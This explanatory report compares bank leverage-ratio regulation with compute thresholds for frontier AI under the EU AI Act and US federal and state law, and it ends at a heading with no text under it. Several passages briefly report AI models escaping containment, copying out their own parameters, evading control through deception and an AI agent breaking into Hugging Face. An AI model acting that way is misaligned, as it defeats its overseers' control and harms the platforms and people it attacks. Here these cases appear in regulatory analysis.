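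Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013), in *Bank Capital*, tested whether banks in several countries had higher stock returns if they entered the financial crisis with more capital. Differences in capital had little effect before the crisis, but during it better-capitalised banks had higher returns, and the link was closer with the leverage ratio than with the risk-adjusted one. The benefit of capital was greatest among larger banks. The study uses stock returns from the start of 2006 to early 2009, so it measures what investors believed about banks in a panic, and investors could have been reacting to a ratio they found easier to understand. Even so, Demirgüç-Kunt concluded on a World Bank blog that a minimum leverage ratio should supplement the risk-based rules, because risk is very hard to measure in large and complex banks.

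Banks have disputed this evidence. *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites research by The Clearing House, a trade group for large banks. The group also compared how well the two ratios predicted failures in the crisis, and the article uses the results to illustrate the leverage ratio's flaws. The group's members had an obvious interest in a lower requirement, but the small-bank results show that a reasonable sample can produce such a finding.

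The large-bank sample is the most relevant one for Basel III, which the Committee wrote for international banks. But it is small, with 37 failures in a single crisis, and Haldane and Madouros described their results as preliminary. Predicting failures is also different from preventing them. Banks with low leverage ratios may have taken many kinds of risk, in which case forcing them to raise the ratio would have removed only some of the danger.

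### When the backstop binds

A leverage ratio changes behaviour at the banks it binds and at some banks close to the limit. The number of banks affected depends heavily on how high the requirement is set. In the United States, where the largest banks had to meet 5% or 6% instead of 3%, it was the binding requirement for most of them in 2024. American Banker also reports that many other banks were close enough to the limit to consider it in their capital planning.

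Banks bound by the leverage ratio gain little from holding safe assets. Under a 3% requirement, a bank with an exposure measure of 1,000 and risk-weighted assets of 250 can replace government bonds with higher-paying corporate loans until its risk-weighted assets reach about 353, without needing any more capital.

The European Central Bank study by Grill and colleagues is the main attempt to measure how much risk banks add in response to the leverage ratio. In their data, banks bound by the requirement raised their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The risk-weighted assets of the bank in the example would rise from 250 to between 265 and 275, well short of 353. Grill and colleagues estimate that with a 3% leverage requirement, banks could raise the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by six points and still be less likely to fall into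 distress than before. An earlier draft by Grill and Lang, based on a large sample of EU banks, reports a significant fall in the failure probability of highly leveraged banks.

On these numbers, the leverage ratio does encourage banks to take more risk, but not enough to cancel the benefit. The study may underestimate the added risk because it relies on risk-weighted assets, which the German evidence suggests can understate the risk of new loans. Risk-weighted assets also stay the same when a bank swaps one asset for a riskier one with the same weight. Given the gap between 2.5 and six points, the benefit could survive a good deal of hidden risk-taking, but the true amount could be larger.

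The estimates also apply to a 3% requirement. A bank that must hold 5% or 6% has more capital to absorb losses, but it can take on far more risk before the risk-based rule constrains it.

### The end of the quarter

The reported ratio usually reflects a single day at the end of the quarter, so banks can also improve it without changing what they do for most of the year. Securities financing is the easiest item to reduce because many of these loans last only a day or a few days, and banks can decline to renew them.

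The bank in the previous section has 58 of securities financing in its exposure measure of 1,000. With 29 of Tier 1 capital, its leverage ratio is 2.9%, which is too low. If it lets the securities financing run off just before the reporting date, its exposure falls to 942 and it can report 3.08%. It can resume the business a few days later. But anyone who relied on the bank for short-term cash has had to find it elsewhere, at the same time as customers of other banks that cut back for the same reason.

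Supervisors have long known that banks dress up their accounts for reporting dates. In the speech that BIS republished, Haldane and Madouros mention that American regulators began in 1869 to demand reports from national banks on surprise dates to prevent this. The reports are still known as call reports. The Basel Committee said in 2018 that window-dressing of the leverage ratio was unacceptable, and later told large banks to disclose a ratio that uses daily averages for securities financing. The largest American banks already had to average their balance-sheet assets over the quarter.

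Averaging the leverage ratio makes it expensive for a bank to shrink just for the reporting date, since it has to stay smaller for weeks to change the average much. Averaging works because supervisors can observe the same quantity on any day. They can't check risk weights as easily, because a bank can use the same optimistic model every day.

### The United States lowers its requirement

The American requirement came under pressure in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Investors sold large amounts of Treasury bonds, banks ended up holding many of them, and customers moved cash into deposits. Banks' balance sheets grew as they took on Treasuries and reserves (their own deposits at the Federal Reserve). Both have a risk weight of zero but count in full towards the leverage ratio.

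On 1 April the Federal Reserve allowed parent companies to leave Treasuries and reserves out of the exposure measure for a year. It wanted banks to keep trading Treasuries and lending to households and firms. In May, regulators offered subsidiaries the same relief. Those that accepted it needed approval before paying dividends to their parents. A parent with an exposure measure of 1,000 and a 5% requirement needed 50 of capital. If 150 of its assets were Treasuries and reserves, the exclusion lowered the capital it needed to 42.5.

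The relief went further than the Basel exemption for central bank deposits, because it also covered Treasuries and did not raise the minimum ratio in return. Exempting Treasuries gives the leverage ratio the same weakness as a zero risk weight, because it then requires no capital against a fall in bond prices. The Federal Reserve let the relief expire on schedule at the end of March 2021, a year before interest rates began to rise and bond prices fell sharply.

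Regulators returned to the problem in June 2025, proposing to lower the requirement itself so that it would bind less often and leave banks freer to hold and trade Treasuries. Two Federal Reserve governors, Michael Barr and Adriana Kugler, voted against the proposal. Barr said it would reduce required capital at the banking subsidiaries by about $210 billion and make a failure more likely. He expected banks to pay out much of the money to shareholders or put it into more profitable activities, and to use little of it in the Treasury market. Supporters replied that most of the capital would have to stay within each banking group, because requirements for the parent companies would hardly fall.

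The regulators adopted the final rule in November 2025, and it took effect on 1 April 2026. Treasuries and reserves remain in the exposure measure, but the leverage ratio now binds over a narrower range of average risk weights. On the Basel figures, the top of that range fell from about 48% to about 38% for a parent with a 2% surcharge.

The rule is too recent to show whether Barr or its supporters were right. The case for it is strongest for a bank whose risk weights are accurate, because the old requirement made that bank hold extra capital against safe assets. If a bank's weights are too low, the rule removes capital that would have absorbed some of its losses. The 2013 exercises and the German study suggest that both kinds of bank exist, and a supervisor cannot easily tell them apart in advance.

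## The EU's rebuttable presumption at 10^25 operations

The AI Act's compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party proves otherwise. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classed as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (a systemic-risk model), and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, whereas a bank has no similar procedure for escaping the leverage ratio.

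The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from such capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security on a large scale. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

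The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply these rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review them as technology and markets change. In April 2026, the version on the Commission's download page was still the original from July 2025.

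### What counts as training compute

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 120 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, which under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the compute used for all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines generalize this, so developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

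In this example, some of the training text is synthetic. The developer had a larger model with 400 billion parameters write 2 trillion tokens, then kept the best quarter for training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The discarded text counts too, because the developer had to generate all the text to select the best quarter. If reinforcement learning takes another 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

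Developers can leave out compute that does not make the model more capable, such as that used for evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). They can also leave out compute used for failed experiments, for generating publicly available synthetic data, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The most important exclusion is probably for distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. The developer counts the compute that generated those outputs if the data is private, but not the compute that trained the larger model. If the 400-billion-parameter model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, none of that counts towards the new model's total, even though it is more than three times as large. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its official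 compute figure.

The guidelines let developers choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25 without realising that it had crossed the threshold. However, it must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as work on the same model, even after release, so later updates can push it over the threshold. Unlike a bank, which can reduce its exposure before a reporting date, a developer cannot reduce a model's cumulative compute.

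### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The guidelines expect developers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve chips in advance. If the developer in the example planned the synthetic data and reinforcement learning from the start, it would therefore have to notify the Commission before it had a model to evaluate.

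In the notification, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the estimate, including any approximations. If the developer fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic-risk model and may fine the developer. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, so failing to notify does not delay them.

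### What the developer can argue

With its notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, it can claim either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still poses no systemic risk.

A developer making a claim about capabilities should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. It might make these forecasts using scaling laws, by testing smaller versions of the model and extrapolating. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that could affect capabilities, including the model's architecture and size, its training data and methods, the kinds of input and output it handles, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once.

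The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. The developer in the example is only about 10% over the threshold, so it would have a reasonable case if its model scored well below the most advanced models. A developer at 10^26 operations would find it much harder to persuade the Commission.

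Models are judged high-impact by comparison with the most advanced models, so the capability level needed to qualify rises over time, while the 10^25 figure stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The word "exceptionally" suggests that successful rebuttals should be rare, but more developers will have plausible arguments for rebuttal as the leading models improve.

Under the guidelines, a developer cannot escape classification by showing that its safeguards, such as filters or refusal training, reduce the risk. Those safeguards count towards its duty to mitigate risk once the model is classified. Similarly, a bank generally cannot use collateral to reduce its exposure measure under the leverage ratio.

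The developer must comply with the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it sends the developer a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond. A rejection confirms the classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, which would presumably include getting strong benchmark results after forecasting weak ones. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

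Article 52 sets out no procedure for removing a model that entered the class because of its compute and has since fallen behind the most advanced models. It provides for periodic reassessment only of models that the Commission itself designated.

### Classification below the threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be a systemic-risk model. Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities. Developers and regulators are supposed to assess those capabilities with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, and the compute threshold is only a shortcut for establishing that a model has them. In principle, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would become a systemic-risk model as soon as its capabilities matched those of the best models.

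This route depends on the Commission specifying which tools and benchmarks to use through delegated acts (detailed rules that the Act empowers it to adopt). It had not adopted any when the guidelines appeared. Until it does, according to the guidelines, the duty to notify arises only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or a developer heavily modifies an existing systemic-risk model. A developer with a very capable model below the threshold could therefore be subject to the heavier duties without having a clear test to determine this. According to the European Commission (2025), outside experts worked on methods for categorising models between September 2024 and June 2025, and their work could help the Commission write such a test.

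The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must then show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII. According to a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, these include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and other users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. Under Annex XIII, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

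Under these criteria, designation depends on more than a model's capability. A model slightly behind the leaders but built into thousands of businesses could qualify because of its reach, and compute is only one of several factors. The developer's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

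Designation lets the Commission add a dangerous model that the compute threshold misses. But someone has to notice the model first, which is harder when its developer has no duty to notify. The Commission can't use designation to remove models, so a model wrongly caught by the threshold has to leave the class through rebuttal.

### The 10^23 threshold and the one-third rule

The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose at a much lower compute threshold, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because several of its reference examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

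The threshold is meant to correspond to a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data, but training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data. One of the Commission's example models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls just below the threshold, while another has only 600 million but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Stack reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used enough compute to meet the threshold, and another 126 that might have.

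Capability can override the 10^23 threshold in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can count as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act exempts some free and open-source models from the documentation duties, but not systemic-risk models.

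The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. When a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the limit, the modified version is also presumed to be a systemic-risk model, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the corresponding duties.

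The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It admits that few modifications currently qualify. To reach a third of the example model's compute, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more tokens. But compute is a poor guide to the risk from small modifications, because fine-tuning on a billion tokens could be enough to weaken the model's safeguards, yet uses only about one five-thousandth of the required compute. Under the guidelines, the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat such a case differently.

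### The duties under Article 55

Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) includes adversarial testing, another name for red-teaming, in this list. The duties depend on evaluation results to different degrees:

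| Duty | Does it depend on evaluation results? | What remains open to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | No | Which tests to run and how thoroughly |
| Assess systemic risks | No | How to interpret the evidence |
| Mitigate systemic risks | Yes | Which safeguards are sufficient |
| Report serious incidents | No | Whether an event is serious enough |
| Secure the model and its infrastructure | Mostly not | What level of protection is adequate |

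Suppose the example model can carry out serious cyberattacks, but its developer's tests fail to reveal this. The developer would have little reason to add safeguards against cyberattacks, such as monitoring users or restricting access, and the 10^25 threshold does not require any particular safeguard. The developer would still have to protect the model from theft and continue assessing it, including after release. Later assessments might reveal the capability, but they might also miss it again if the developer uses the same tests.

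A developer must report certain incidents however well its model performed in evaluations. Under the guidelines, these include serious cybersecurity breaches affecting the model, including theft of its parameters and the model copying them out by itself. They also include the harms that the Act lists for AI systems generally, such as deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports can lead to better safeguards afterwards, but they cannot absorb any of the damage as a bank's capital would.

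Cybersecurity is the closest of the five duties to a fixed requirement because it is preventive and applies to every systemic-risk model. However, Article 55 requires only an "adequate" level of protection. A developer that believes its model is fairly harmless may consider weaker security adequate, so a mistaken evaluation could affect this duty too.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. The Code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for systemic-risk models, safety and security. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

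Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they will assess and manage systemic risk. They decide in advance how much risk they would accept, then compare their assessment of the model with that level before going ahead. The developer therefore sets the standard and runs most of the tests, although the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can object to both. Bank regulators also allow internal risk models, but they set the minimum capital ratio themselves.

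Other parts of the Code apply whatever the evaluations find. Its deadlines for an initial incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the general-purpose AI (GPAI) Code's rules on internal organisation. Developers must decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it day to day, who supports and monitors those managers, and who checks that the whole process works. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

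Banks divide responsibility for risk in much the same way. The arrangement could make evaluations more reliable, because people outside the development team are responsible for questioning the results. But it does not limit the consequences if everyone involved reaches the wrong conclusion.

Developers that do not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show how their own measures are sufficient. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing those measures with the Code and explaining any gaps. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and model access. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce fines for those that do. Only harmonised European standards, not the Code, can create a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is meant to serve until those standards are ready.

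### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the 2025 date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and order a model's withdrawal from the EU market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

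The European Commission can check a developer's results by running its own evaluations. Outside evaluators might find a danger that the developer missed, especially if they use different tests, but they could also make the same mistakes. According to the guidelines, external evaluation is still developing and early methods may be inconsistent. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models, which would presumably place evaluators inside the companies.

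The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq describes one set of requests about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

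These requests came soon after a serious incident in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. The duty to report incidents therefore appears to have informed the regulator even before it could impose fines.

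The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which they lost control of their models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, the questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects on the EU, and the companies' changes to their risk assessments and security. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, contributed some of the questions.

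Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the Commission's November account of the panel's work nor the press coverage of its first enforcement actions mentions such a list, a successful rebuttal or a designation. It is therefore unclear whether any exist, and outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the Commission applies the word "exceptionally".

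Some websites claim that the Commission designated three models in May 2026. This is doubtful, though possible, since the Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025. The Commission appointed its scientific panel only in June 2026, so the panel could not have prompted a designation in May. Leading models would also rarely need designation, because most should enter the class through their compute.

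Enforcement still depends heavily on information from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about both evaluation results and compute. The case for the threshold rests partly on compute being easy to verify, yet under Article 52 the Commission starts from the developer's own estimate.

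## Fixed compute lines in United States rules

The main American rules for advanced AI models use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They give developers no procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold is harmless. A model with a trillion parameters reaches that level after about 17 trillion training tokens. The EU's presumption applies to the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, but at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP the model is below the American threshold.

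### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 started from a definition based on capability. The Federal Register text (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model also met the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt it.

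Applying this definition directly would have meant testing every candidate model, so section 4.2 used compute instead. It required the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models had to be reported and to update the technical conditions regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Integer operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

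For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. By the usual formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would cross it after about 830 billion tokens. The threshold was presumably lower because specialised biological models were thought to be capable of being dangerous at a much smaller size. Since the lower threshold applied only when most of the training data was biological, a general model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of them on biological data, would have used ten times the biological threshold on that data without having to be reported.

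Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and describe any measures they had taken to improve those results or strengthen security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to submit the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

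The order therefore required companies to disclose test results without setting a standard that a model had to meet. Before the guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to submit. A company could also have reported that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, released the model anyway and still complied with section 4.2. If bank regulation worked this way, banks would send supervisors their own risk estimates but would not have to hold a minimum amount of capital.

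The order also had no rebuttal procedure, so a developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations owed the reports even if its model did badly on every dangerous task. This mattered less than it would in the EU, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold had to do some paperwork rather than meet a full set of safety duties. The EU can also designate individual models. Under the order, Commerce could change the technical conditions for everyone, but section 4.2 gave it no procedure for adding a single dangerous model that fell below them.

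Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. The reporting threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40%. From the cluster reports, officials could learn who had the capacity to train a model above the 10^26-operation threshold, even if a developer failed to report one. Under the order, Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models on their chips.

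### The federal rule that never arrived

In September 2024, Commerce tried to turn the reporting duty into a standing regulation with the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of models above 10^26 operations and of large clusters, including their plans for the next six months. The bureau would have sent follow-up questions. The proposal kept the order's figure for cluster capacity but raised the minimum network speed for reportable clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

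Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Federal policy has since relied on voluntary access. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), a June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. It explicitly rules out licensing or any requirement for approval before release. Officials could run their own tests, which could give them more useful information than the 2023 order did, but only if developers agree to take part.

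Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. The bill would set a uniform national standard and require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

In 2024, California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

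When a rule requires a model to meet both a compute test and a cost test, the harder test to meet determines which models the rule covers. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. If prices halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold without any decision by a regulator. At higher prices, the compute test could have been harder to meet.

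The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A late version of the bill from the California Legislature would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether cost and computation should decide who is regulated, or whether the state should assess a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic functions, and that it applied regardless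 of whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that assessing actual risks requires an evaluation, and someone must choose which models to evaluate. Evaluating every model would burden thousands of developers whose models pose little danger, while a compute threshold exempts most of them before any testing begins. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made a related point in its defence. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he stressed the rules applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most smaller startups.

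This reply is persuasive about cost but does not address Newsom's concern about small, dangerous models, because a rule that exempts most developers also exempts any of them whose model is dangerous. Newsom's alternative would be hard to apply, because his message gave no simple way to identify which models needed a risk assessment. The lower biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 was one possible compromise, but it works only for dangers that regulators can link to a particular kind of training data.

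Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes lighter duties at the same 10^26 threshold. In a finding included in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature concedes part of his objection. It acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

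### How compute and revenue combine in state law

California, New York and Illinois now have laws with nearly identical triggers. All three call a general-purpose model a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

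Passing the compute test alone brings limited duties, while passing both brings the duties most closely connected to evaluations:

| Duty | Compute above 10^26 | Compute above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
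| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement about the company | No | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Illinois |

The basic facts include a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but need not include test results. A startup that has raised $3 billion from investors but earned no revenue could therefore train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations without having to publish a risk assessment. If its revenue later passed $500 million, the heavier duties would apply from the start of the next calendar year, even if the model had not changed.

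California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they decide whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe, what they do about those risks and how they use outside evaluators. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and tests. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage the risks. A developer that sets a very high threshold for what counts as dangerous can comply with the law as long as it follows its own framework.

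The framework and incident-reporting requirements apply only to frontier models, whatever the developer's revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue needs neither a framework nor incident reports for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. None of the three laws lets a developer rebut its classification, and their definitions include no power to designate a model below the compute threshold as a frontier model.

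California's law has applied since January 2026. At the end of August, LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) still listed the text from September 2025 as the latest version. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature, while the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself.

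New York's version has changed more. As enacted in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to JD Supra. The startup in the example would probably have met that definition, since 5 × 10^26 operations cost about $350 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

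The original act also covered distilled models if their compute cost more than $5 million. At the same prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the ordinary threshold, so the provision could have covered some small but capable models that the ordinary threshold misses.

The legislature replaced both provisions in an amendment that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New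 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, so the state's bank regulator will also oversee AI developers. Large frontier developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement applies whatever a model's evaluations show, but the statement covers only matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and does not make the model any safer. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

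Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 keeps the same compute and revenue tests but adds annual independent audits. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

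The engrossed bill, an earlier text published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would give auditors access to unredacted documents and bar them from having a financial interest in the developer. They would report on the developer's internal controls and on whether it had substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped a test promised in its framework. But if the developer ran the test as promised and missed a dangerous capability, the auditor could still find that it had complied. German banks' risk models similarly passed supervisory review and still understated defaults.

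All three laws cover few models for now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful exceed 10^26 operations, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It adds that the laws can apply to developers anywhere if people in these states can use their models.

### Which models each rule misses

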